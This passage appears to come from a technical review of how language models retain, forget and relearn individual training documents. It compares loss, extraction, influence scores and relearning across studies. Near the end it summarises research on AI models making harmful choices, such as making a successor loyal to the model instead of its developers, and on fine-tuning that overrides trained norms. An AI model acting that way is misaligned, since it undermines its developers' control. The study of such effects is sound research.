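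The most promising approach to measuring retention is to trace a document's influence through the training run itself. *Small edits, large models* (2026) uses a method called MAGIC, which saves the optimizer's state at every step and works backwards through all the updates to find how each document contributed to the final loss on a query. A document that was never in the run has no update to trace, so the problem of unseen documents doesn't arise in the same way. In ten fine-tuning runs, MAGIC's predictions ranked the effects of leaving out groups of documents in exactly the right order. The scores still depend on the order in which the model sees the documents, so the experiment used several seeds. Saving every step of a long pretraining run would also take an enormous amount of storage.

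For most testers, influence scores are best used to decide which documents to remove. If the ferry report is known to be in the training data, the documents that score highest for the question about the harbour master may include a reworded version from a local news site that a search for shared phrases would miss. The tester can then resume training from a checkpoint saved before the model saw any of these pages, train one branch with all of them and one with none, and measure the difference directly.

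## How the measures diverge across checkpoints

A document can pass different tests at different points in training. Researchers can only show this by running several measures on the same documents, because differences between separate studies may come from their texts or models. The Hubble models allow several such comparisons.

### Loss and extraction on the same passages

Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted texts into the training corpus, including Wikipedia and book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. Each model has a twin trained on the same corpus without these texts.

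The Wikipedia passages were scored by average log-probability per token and by an extraction test that gave the model 50 tokens and required it to reproduce the next 100 exactly. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a passage raised its log-probability by a statistically significant amount, but exact reproduction showed no difference until passages had 16 copies.

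The passages and the model were the same, so the gap comes from the measures. Training can make a passage much more probable without making it probable enough to extract.

The loss result is an average over many passages, and identifying one passage is much harder. Wei and colleagues also used loss for membership inference on passages from little-read books. These are the AUCs for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

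| Copies of each passage | 8-billion-parameter model | Its twin, which never trained on the passages | 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 | 0.504 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.730 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.999 |

The twin's scores show how far the AUC differs from 0.5 when the model has no memory of any passage. With one copy, the larger model's score is hardly better than its twin's. Loss separates almost every passage from the controls only at 64 copies in the larger model and 256 in the smaller one. Someone testing a single passage without a reference model would therefore need far more than four copies.

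### What happens after the last copy

All these results describe finished models. To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The finished model did not appear to have memorized the texts when every copy came in the first quarter. When the copies all came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on the same copies spread across the whole run.

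Schwarzschild and colleagues found the opposite with a learning rate that fell towards zero. Hubble's learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so copies seen late in training still had an effect.

Every 2,000 steps, Wei and colleagues also tested the four models that each had insertions in only one quarter of training, using texts with 256 copies. One measure was the log-probability of the Wikipedia passages. The other used pairs of paraphrased sentences from news articles and tested whether the model gave the higher probability to the one it had trained on, which was chosen at random. Both scores rose while the models were training on the copies, peaked around the last copy and then fell.

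Repetition did not make the memory permanent. The first-quarter model was trained on a copy of each text about every 47 steps, then trained for another 36,000 steps, or about 75 billion tokens, without any of the texts. Jagielski and colleagues saw a similar decline in canary exposure.

Both of Hubble's forgetting curves are based on probabilities, so they don't show whether the model loses the ability to reproduce a passage before its loss on that passage returns to normal. The results for 4 and 16 copies make that order likely, since a fading memory should become too weak for exact reproduction while it still lowers the loss. But a passage that had 256 copies and was then partly forgotten may differ from one that only ever had four, and Hubble does not report extraction results for the checkpoints on these curves.

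### Knowledge tests that disagree with verbatim tests

Hubble's invented biographies list details such as a birthplace, an occupation, an email address and a long random identifier. For biographies that appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens recovered the next detail almost every time when the prompt contained all the preceding text. It succeeded much less often when the prompt contained only the person's name.

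The results also varied between details in the same biography. The model could complete the random identifier when given the full preceding text, but when given only the name, it continued with a generic statement. It could complete email addresses from every kind of prompt. A tester who asks about only one detail could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the rest of the document.

Wei and colleagues trained another pair of models on reworded biographies. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write a different version for every copy and a program to check that each version contained all the details. They asked the 8-billion-parameter models to choose a missing detail from a list of candidates. With the rest of the original biography in the prompt, the model trained on identical copies was right 100 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the model trained on rewordings. With only the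 name in the prompt, the model trained on rewordings did better when the number of copies was high.

This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes facts easier to retrieve, and the evidence comes from a larger model whose other training data was ordinary web text. However, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings could not generate the details, and models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, answered the original questions no better than chance.

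Some of the measures moved in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs in which each user had an invented username, but withheld each user's persona, a short description that might mention dancing or a dislike of country music. As the models memorized the chats more strongly, they gave the matching personas a lower probability. Yet for chats with 64 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username for a persona from ten options 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

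Training on a text can lower a test score. Wei and colleagues put some questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests what a word in a sentence refers to, into the training data in multiple-choice form. When they tested the same questions as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A score below that for held-back questions is also a lasting effect of training, so a tester who looks only for improvement would miss it.

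These knowledge tests used finished models, so they show which traces form but not how quickly each fades. Chang and colleagues measured retainability across successive checkpoints, but they compared only different kinds of prompt and scored them all by probability.

### Texts that fail a test and pass it later

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found texts that a model could not reproduce at one checkpoint but could at a later one, although it had apparently trained on them only once. They call this latent memorization in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*.

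One study tested Pythia-1B every 3,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 43,000, and ran the same kind of test on Amber-7B, another open model. Each prompt contained 32 tokens of a text from early in training. The researchers generated 64 more tokens with greedy decoding and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the original. To exclude simple, repetitive text, they kept only texts that a compression program could not shrink below 80 per cent of their original size.

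The edit distances fluctuated but showed no overall trend. From one checkpoint to the next, they fell about as often as they rose. Some texts were more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

Duan and colleagues tested whether the model had already stored these texts at step 10,000 by adding a little random noise to every weight. They did this 200 times and kept the best output for each text. These outputs were about as close to the originals as the model's outputs at step 19,000. The same procedure did not recover texts that had never become extractable or texts that the model had not yet trained on.

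Taking 200 samples from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures also failed to recover the latent texts reliably. But the latent texts had much lower loss than the two comparison groups, so Duan and colleagues recommend using low loss as a warning sign. They conclude that the model retained the texts throughout, and that further training affects such memories much like random noise, hiding them at some checkpoints and revealing them at others.

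### Testing the claim of persistence

Keeping the best of 200 outputs makes success more likely. If noise had a 1 per cent chance of bringing out a text on each attempt, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 87 per cent of the time. But the comparison texts also had 200 attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference.

The way Duan and colleagues chose the texts is a bigger problem. They counted a text as latent only if a later checkpoint came close to reproducing it, and they describe no such requirement for the unseen texts. If a model can nearly predict a text for any reason, it is more likely to reproduce that text both at a later checkpoint and when noise changes its weights. A fairer control would be unseen texts that a later checkpoint reproduced before the model had trained on them. If noise also made the model reproduce those texts, recovering a text this way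 would not be evidence that the model had retained it.

The published examples suggest that stock wording could be one such reason. One example is an automatic reply in a chat channel that tells Spanish speakers where to find help. At later checkpoints, the model produced a differently worded version of this reply, which suggests it had learned several versions. Another example is a blog's disclaimer advising readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. The compression filter would not remove such a disclaimer, because it detects repetition within a text, not copies on other websites.

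*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, by Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), gives another reason to suspect formulaic text. Of the sequences that Pythia-1B reproduced in their tests, 75.1 per cent were code, mathematical expressions or similarly structured text, and only 5.5 per cent were free prose. They sampled the same number of sequences from each source, so these shares may differ across the whole corpus.

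Near-duplicates are also hard to rule out, even though both corpora had been deduplicated. When Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis of the fluctuations, they also excluded texts whose 64-token continuation shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another training text. But the stock sentence in the blog disclaimer is only about 26 tokens long, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, and the blog's own name comes next. Another blog could use the same disclaimer under its own name without triggering the filter.

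Partial copies could matter a lot, because in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, many completions survived the deletion of exact copies but hardly any survived the deletion of partial ones. Duan and colleagues' filter is much closer to a search for exact copies, so some of the texts it treats as seen once may have had many partial copies.

The failure of repeated sampling suggests that the model was uncertain at several tokens, but not that the text was beyond its normal output. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4 at one position and 0.9 at the other 63. A single sample then has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of reproducing the whole continuation, and 200 samples would all fail about nine times out of ten. If the other 63 tokens each had a probability of 0.99, at least one of the 200 samples would almost certainly succeed. Calculating the continuation's probability directly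 would have been a better test.

Low loss doesn't show that the model remembers the document either, because stock wording also has a low loss. The experiment is good evidence that a model can still retain a text it fails to reproduce in one greedy extraction test, but much weaker evidence that a single exposure left a permanent memory.

### How persistence can coexist with decay

Hubble's forgetting curves average over all the texts that Wei and colleagues assigned to appear 256 times in the training data, including any that the model memorized poorly. Duan and colleagues selected texts because they had become extractable, then perturbed the model's weights to recover them. If a model trains on 10,000 texts and keeps a strong memory of only 100, the average effect could fall by almost 99 per cent while those 100 remain easy to extract.

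The lack of a trend in Duan and colleagues' full set of texts may also arise because the model had not memorized the vast majority of them at either of the first two checkpoints. The edit distance for a text that the model never memorized would fluctuate around a high value in any case. A large number of such texts could hide a decline in the model's memory of the few it had memorized.

Most of the decay may also have happened before the measurements began. With the decay constant of 0.25 that Chang and colleagues measured, a text that lost half of its peak gain within the first 1,000 steps would lose only another 15 per cent of the peak gain between steps 10,000 and 40,000. Checkpoints 3,000 steps apart could easily miss the fast decline and show only an apparent plateau.

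Edit distance can also stay the same while the probability of a text changes a lot. If greedy decoding goes wrong at the third token, the rest of the output may have little in common with the original, and the distance stays high whether the correct third token has a probability of 0.4 or 0.0001. Loss on a set of texts could therefore fall across checkpoints while their edit distance stays flat.

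A minority of memories may persist, since Eichin and colleagues found that other data did little damage to memorized texts with few copies. They too studied only texts the model had already memorized, so their result does not show what happens to a typical document.

Random assignment could separate the two explanations. In the design with 600 reports, a tester could add the same random noise to both branches and test both on every report. If only the branch trained on a report recovered it, stock wording would not explain the recovery.

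### Personal data that becomes extractable again

Later training can also make a document extractable by teaching the model something similar. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, one copy of each, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training, gave each checkpoint 25,000 short prompts taken at random from the web, and searched its output for the addresses.

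Some addresses disappeared from the output and came back later, when new training text shared names or other fragments with them. Other addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them but became extractable later. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses.

To test whether the overlapping text was responsible, the researchers took 177 cases of assisted memorization and went back to the checkpoint before each address became extractable. They removed the passages that contained names from the address and repeated that stretch of training. Afterwards, 167 of the addresses (94 per cent) were no longer extractable.

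Part of this effect may come from changing the training data at all. In a smaller experiment with four addresses, Borkar and colleagues replaced the later training text with other text from the same dataset, without deliberately removing overlapping names. On average, the address became extractable in 35.7 per cent of trials and did not in about 64 per cent. The difference between 64 and 94 per cent still suggests that the overlap matters, but four addresses are too few to measure how much.

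It is also unclear how much of an address the model memorized and how much it constructed. Many addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a common domain, so a model that has just trained on text about John McCarthy might produce john.mccarthy@gmail.com even if that address was never in its training data. Borkar and colleagues confirmed that the model did not produce the addresses before fine-tuning. A stronger control would be to train the model on the overlapping text but not on the address.

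In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the model again from the start. The new model produced addresses that the first had not. These addresses already had a low perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in the first model, similar to that of the addresses it had produced. Addresses that no model ever produced had a higher perplexity. As with Duan and colleagues' latent texts, a low loss identified text that was close to becoming extractable.

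Fine-tuning on a small dataset full of email addresses differs greatly from pretraining, so these rates will not carry over. But similar reversals occur over longer training runs. *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024) found that models often forgot examples and memorized them again, sometimes repeatedly. Memorization rates were highest early in training and at the very end, and lowest in the middle.

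A tester can't assume that a text extracted at two checkpoints was extractable at every point between them. Borkar and colleagues cite an earlier study of Pythia that did not find a high correlation between the sequences memorized at different checkpoints of the same run.

Leybzon and Kervadec found that examples memorized early were more likely to stay memorized, and they tentatively recommend placing sensitive data in the middle of training. Wei and colleagues recommend placing it early, because memorization of the texts inserted early in Hubble's training had faded by the end. Both findings can be true, because the examples Leybzon and Kervadec followed had already passed a memorization test, while Wei and colleagues measured randomly assigned texts whether or not the model had memorized them. Hubble's result is more useful for deciding where to put a new document, since nobody knows in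 advance whether the model will memorize it.

### Influence that changes size and sign

Influence scores can also change between checkpoints without any forgetting. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a method that doesn't require the inverse Hessian. They sampled many slightly different sets of model weights around a checkpoint and recorded the losses on two texts, *i* and *j*. If the losses rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and giving *i* more weight in training should lower the loss on *j*, whereas it should raise that loss if the covariance is negative.

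Now suppose the model is moving from one way of handling its data, *U*, to another, *V*. If a share π of the sampled weights is in state *U* and the rest in *V*, the covariance includes the term

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where μ is a text's average loss in each state. This term is largest when the samples are evenly split and disappears when they are all in one state.

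For example, suppose moving from *U* to *V* lowers the loss on text *i* by 1 nat but raises the loss on text *j* by 0.5 nats. At the midpoint, the term is 0.25 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.125. If the covariance between the two texts is otherwise 0.05, it falls to −0.075 at the midpoint, so training on *i* lowers the loss on *j* before and after the transition but raises it in the middle.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, training on the dog example helped it with the sparrow. Once it began to distinguish mammals from birds, training on the dog example worsened the network's predictions for the sparrow. Retraining the network without the dog example gave a similar pattern. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when that example's influence was at its peak.

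Across successive checkpoints of Pythia, the influence between tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text grew from about step 128 until about step 30,000, then fell. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became negative.

Lee and colleagues did not check the Pythia scores by retraining. But in a smaller language model, giving repeated patterns extra weight just as the model began to learn them sped up learning more than doing so earlier. The results concern types of token, not individual documents.

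These reversals are a particular problem for methods such as TracIn, which add up influence over many checkpoints. A document that made the model better at answering a question early in training and worse at it later could receive a total near zero, even though it mattered at both stages. A change of sign also doesn't show that the model has forgotten the document, because the document's effect can change as the model learns other things.

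### Influence measured by progress towards the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoided choosing a query at all. They defined the influence of a training update as how far it moved the weights towards their final values. If θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of weights before step *t* and θ\* is the final set, the score for a batch is

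$$\lVert \theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert \theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

For a model with one weight that ends at 4, an update from 1 to 2 scores (4 − 1)² − (4 − 2)² = 5. An update from 5 to 6 scores (4 − 5)² − (4 − 6)² = −3, because it moves the weight away from its final value. The calculation that divides a batch's score among its examples uses each example's gradient and assumes a simpler optimizer than the one that trained the models.

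Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 training runs, each with 154 checkpoints, of Pythia and related models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Among the examples with high scores, text about literature was relatively prominent early in training, while science and computing texts became more prominent later. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average influence peaked around step 40,000. Nearly all examples moved the weights towards their final values in the first half of training, but 8 to 10 per cent moved them away near the end.

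The rankings depend on which checkpoint is treated as final. Using step 140,000 instead of step 143,000 hardly changed them (rank correlation 0.997), but much earlier endpoints gave markedly different rankings. The choice of target also matters. When Nishida and colleagues used a TracIn-style score to measure the effect on held-out texts from particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science.

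This measure can't show whether the model retained a document. It records the direction of an update when the update happens, so an early document can score highly even if later training erases everything specific to it. Many documents on the same subject could also push the weights in the same direction. The results show that different kinds of text shape a model at different stages of training, but the model could have retained or forgotten any particular document.

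Biderman and colleagues note that later data generally has more influence on a model's behavior. Nishida and colleagues' scores peaked in the middle of training and then declined. These findings are compatible because how far a text moves the weights is different from how visibly it affects the finished model. For example, Hubble's late insertions left stronger traces even though the learning rate was lower.

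### Which measures the studies shared

| Study | Texts | Measures applied to the same texts | Results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Wikipedia passages | Loss and extraction | Loss only |
| Wei and colleagues | Invented biographies | Loss, completion and knowledge tests | None, finished models only |
| Duan and colleagues | Texts apparently seen once | Extraction and loss | Extraction |
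| Borkar and colleagues | Email addresses | Extraction and loss | Extraction, during fine-tuning |
| Chang and colleagues | Invented passages | Probability on three kinds of knowledge probe | All three |
| Lee and colleagues | Types of token in Pythia | Influence | Influence |

None of these studies applied extraction, loss, knowledge probes and influence to the same documents at the same checkpoints. Together they suggest that loss can reveal a group of memorized passages before exact extraction can, and that the best training for reciting a text may not be the best for recalling its facts when given a name. They don't establish a general order in which the traces of a document disappear.

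The biographies show that a model can recite a detail in context without ever being able to produce it from a name, so the ability to answer a question may be missing from the start. A model therefore doesn't necessarily lose the exact wording first, then the facts, and finally the raised probability. Influence is even harder to place in such an order, because its score could change when the model forgets the document or when it learns something else. These studies did not track a document's loss alongside its influence, so we can't tell which of the two caused a change.

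## Interpreting a mixed set of results

This example and its numbers are invented. A tester checks whether a model retains two documents, A and B, at three checkpoints of one training run. The documents cover unrelated subjects, and the model trained on both shortly before the first checkpoint. A twin model trained on the same batches in the same order, but without A and B. The tester has 40 questions about each document, and the twin answers 30 per cent of them correctly at every checkpoint.

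| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: greedy decoding reproduces a 50-token suffix | Yes | No | No | No (twin) |
| A: probability of that suffix | 0.3 | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10<sup>−15</sup> (control threshold) |
| A: questions answered correctly | 80% | 70% | 65% | 30% (twin) |
| B: log-probability per token, minus the twin's | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
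| B: questions answered correctly | 55% | 35% | 30% | 30% (twin) |
| B: rank of its influence score among 10,000 documents, for a question about its subject | 3 | 5 | 4 | Not yet measured |

### What the tester may conclude about document A

The results still support the claim that the model retains passage A or a near-copy of it, but the evidence is getting weaker. Cooper and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence by the number of powers of ten between the score and the threshold, which the tester calibrated here on matched controls. For A, this margin shrinks from about 14.5 to 9 and then to 3, so the suffix's probability at the third checkpoint is still 1,000 times the threshold. The two failed reproductions don't show that the model has forgotten A, because greedy decoding fails as soon as a single token is less probable than a rival, and the geometric mean of the suffix's token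 probabilities fell from 0.98 to 0.76 and then to 0.58.

Whether the model retains the passage is a separate question from how easily someone could extract it. For a 95 per cent chance of extracting it at least once, they would need 9 samples at the first checkpoint, about 3 million at the second and about 3 trillion at the third. At a thousand samples per second, the last would take about 95 years.

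The tester should also compute the suffix's probability in the twin to rule out a near-copy as the source. If the twin gives it 10<sup>−17</sup>, the model's memory of the passage comes from A. If the twin also gives it 10<sup>−12</sup>, the model would have predicted the passage equally well without A.

The questions provide separate evidence. At the third checkpoint, the model correctly answers 14 more of the 40 questions than the twin does. That gap is more than three standard errors if the questions are independent, and somewhat less convincing if several depend on the same sentence. The model's score fell from 70 to 65 per cent between the second and third checkpoints, but that is a difference of only two questions, too few to show that it had retained less of the document.

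The suffix and question results can't be compared directly, so they don't show that the model lost A's wording and kept its content. The suffix became 300 billion times less probable, while the lead over the twin on questions shrank only from 50 to 35 percentage points. The first figure is so large because it multiplies small losses over 50 tokens. If each token's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.58, the probability of a two-token name would fall only from about 0.95 to 0.33. A fairer comparison scores the same name twice, once in A's original sentence and once as the answer to a question. If the name's probability has dropped to the twin's level in the original sentence but not after the question, the model has kept the fact better than the wording.

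### What the tester may conclude about document B

By the third checkpoint, neither the probability test nor the questions detect any effect of B. The high influence score doesn't change this conclusion, because it estimates how the model would respond to more training on B (sensitivity), not how earlier training on B affected it (contribution). Both terms come from Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*.

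One way to measure a finished model's sensitivity to an example is to train it further on the full dataset and, separately, on the dataset without the example, then average the difference in results over random data orders. Influence functions and simpler gradient scores can both be derived as approximations of this average. In experiments, the simpler scores sometimes matched the real effect well after a little further training, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched it as well as the simpler scores did at their best.

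The tester can fill in the table's missing entry by computing B's rank in the twin. If B ranks just as high there, the score reflects B's relevance to the question rather than retention.

The tester still can't conclude that B left no trace. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, inserting documents in the first 4,000 updates raised their log-probability by an average of 0.084 nats per token at the measured peak. At most 21 per cent of that increase, about 0.018 nats per token, remained at the end of the run. A test on one matched pair usually detects only effects of about 0.077 or more, so it would miss a trace of typical size in a single document like B.

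### Patterns that have more than one explanation

| Pattern | Explanations that remain open | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction stops, but the suffix stays above the control threshold | A threshold effect, in which a token narrowly lost to a rival, or a large and continuing loss | Plot the suffix's probability at every checkpoint, alongside the controls' |
| The suffix is no more probable than the controls, but the model answers questions well | The model lost the wording and kept the content, or other documents support the answers | Ask the twin the same questions |
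| The suffix is above the threshold in both the model and the twin | Near-duplicates in the training data, or controls that are harder to predict than the document | Train a branch without any of the near-duplicates |
| Probability and answers match the twin's, but the influence score is high | Relevance without retention, or a trace too weak for the other tests | Compute the score in the twin, then compare how fast both models relearn the document |
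| The model fails to reproduce a text and succeeds at a later checkpoint | Latent memorization, help from similar text seen in between, or a close result that happened to flip | Repeat the training between the two checkpoints without the similar text |
| The model beats the twin on the document and on held-back documents of the same kind | The model retains the document, or it has become better at that kind of text | Subtract the gain on the held-back documents |

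Support from other documents is easy to underestimate. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a model trained on Wikipedia on 3,221 facts, each with at least ten sentences that mentioned both names involved. The model got 20.5 per cent of the facts right. For the facts it had learned, they then deleted the sentences that mentioned both names and some that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. That model still got 17.3 per cent of the 3,221 facts right, including some that the first model had got wrong. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw could help a model choose Prague as the Czech capital by making Warsaw a less likely answer.

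### Relearning the document

A model and its twin may score the same on a document but respond differently when both are then trained on it. If the model learns the document faster than its twin, its earlier training left something that the other tests missed. Psychologists call this advantage "savings", and Hermann Ebbinghaus described it in human memory in 1885.

The tester makes a fresh copy of each model, trains both copies on the document with the same settings, and records its log-probability *L* after each of a few updates. Let *U* be the set of update counts, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with subscript *T* for the model that trained on the document before and *C* for the twin. Then

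$$\text{savings} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\Big\{\big[L_T(u)-L_T(0)\big]-\big[L_C(u)-L_C(0)\big]\Big\}$$

The tester repeats the procedure with a matched document that neither model has seen. If the first model also learns that document faster, it learns faster in general.

This test is more useful for B than for A because the model already gives A a much higher probability than the twin does, which distorts the comparison. A document that is already fairly probable has less room to improve, which lowers the savings in the formula. If the tester instead counts the updates needed to reach a fixed score, the higher starting probability makes relearning look faster.

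In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) measured savings for individual invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", in the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the right answer. A second trained on the name and the answer as often as the first copy did, but never together, and a third learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on a stream of other new facts. After 100 steps, when the first copy had lost much of its advantage, Zhou taught all of them the right answer.

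Zhou scored each answer by its log-odds, which compare its probability with that of seven alternatives. Over the early updates, facts that a model had learned before gained on average 0.177 nats more than facts whose name and answer it had only seen apart. The result was similar with all three random seeds. Learning an entirely new fact took about four updates, and earlier learning reduced this by about 0.7 of an update, or 18 per cent. The advantage was largest around the second update and almost gone by the sixteenth. Copies of the model that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage, so practice with the question probably doesn't explain it, although the wrong answer may also have interfered with relearning.

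Forgetting in this experiment was partial. When relearning began, the facts learned earlier still led by about 0.4 nats. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted statistically for this lead, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolation. One harsher training method removed almost all of the lead, but Zhou didn't use it because it also ruined the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether relearning can detect a trace of a fact that has returned to control level on every other test, as B has. The average saving over 192 facts was also less than one update, which would be hard to detect for a single document.

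A model can show savings after a more complete loss, but what it retains may then be very general. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, the model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about the same as when the researchers used shuffled audio. Yet when retrained on German, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than a model that had trained only on French. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model that had started with English, so earlier training on a related language explained little of the advantage.

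Plantinga and colleagues then swapped parts of the network with those of a model that had never trained on German. Swapping the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the advantage most. The model apparently relearned German faster because it had kept some features of how German sounds, and there was little sign that it had kept anything more specific. Similarly, a model might relearn the ferry report quickly because it retains the usual style of harbour reports, even if it hasn't retained Edda Quill's name. A third branch trained on a different harbour report instead of this one is therefore a useful extra control.

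The format of the relearning text can cause a similar problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied models after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove particular information. Further training on text with the same sentence structure but different names could bring the removed answers back. If a tester retrains a model on the ferry report and the model then names the harbour master, the familiar format may have restored the answer. The tester can also use this effect as a test, by training both the model and the twin on other reports that have the same format but don't contain the answer. If only the model then names Edda Quill, it must have retained her name.

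The tester also has to check that the model still works after relearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gave unlearned models five of the removed examples again. Models from two unlearning methods regained 90 per cent accuracy on the removed data sooner than models retrained without that data. Models from a third method also recovered quickly, but they had zero accuracy on the data they were supposed to keep, so their quick recovery is poor evidence of retention.

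### When the concern is a broad tendency

Sometimes a tester cares more about how a document affects the model's behavior than about whether the model retains the document's text or facts. For example, a set of stories about AI systems that deceive their operators might make a model more likely to deceive, even if it can't recite or summarize any of them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. They asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of invented situations, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to the model itself or to its developers' goals.

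| Training data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the most relevant to retention. The documents about good behaviour affected choices in situations for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents. Asking a model to complete or recall passages from those documents would not have measured this effect. The effect persisted after both models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the documents about good behaviour.

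These results come from one training run per condition and simple two-option questions. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data, with thousands written for each situation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a single document. Adding up the influence scores of single documents wouldn't solve this problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out that such a sum doesn't give the effect of the group.

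Conversely, a model can know a set of documents well but no longer act on them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

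Both versions knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about equally in conversation, so a knowledge probe would not have revealed the change. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning but still chose the more profitable ship.

Testing whether a model can recall a document's text or knows its facts therefore can't settle whether the document still affects its behaviour. A more direct test is to train one model with the documents and one without, give both the same later training, and compare how they act, including in situations the documents don't describe. The model trained without the documents is needed even when the effect seems to have gone. The charter documents might still affect the model that follows the charter only 13 per cent of the time, because a model with the same fine-tuning but no charter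 documents might follow it even less often.

### Undoing training and removing a capability

If a tester finds that a document still matters, someone may want its effect removed. Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that researchers usually both call unlearning. They reserve that word for removing a whole capability, concept or behaviour, and use "untraining" for undoing the effect of training on particular examples. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the chosen examples and *S*<sub>full</sub> all the examples in *D* of the behaviour that *S* represents. With *A* as the training procedure, the two targets are

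$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

If *S* is one copy of the Saltmere report, *S*<sub>full</sub> might include the other thirty-nine copies and every other account of the accident. A model that had perfectly untrained *S* could still name Edda Quill, because it would have learned her name from the rest of *S*<sub>full</sub>. A model that had unlearned the accident could name her only by guessing.

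How much untraining changes a model depends on the document's influence. If the document has little influence on itself or on other texts, untraining leaves the model almost unchanged. This is probably the case for B at the third checkpoint. If the document strongly influences only itself, the model becomes worse at predicting only that document. If it also influences other texts, the model becomes worse at predicting those too. A's questions are different texts from A, so untraining A would probably lower the model's score on them.

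The two goals also need different tests. If a membership test fails to detect the ferry report, that is evidence that untraining worked, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer describe the accident. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of dangerous knowledge, which a model may still have from other examples even if it shows no sign of having trained on the chosen ones.

Finding all of *S*<sub>full</sub> is easier for some capabilities than for others. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that used words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question. Accuracy on sentences that test this rule fell from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the chance level of 50. When they deleted sentences to remove facts, the effect was much smaller, probably because much of the relevant text doesn't state the fact directly. Triantafillou and colleagues accept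 that very general abilities may have no sensible set of examples to remove, in which case their definition doesn't apply.

### What to publish with the result

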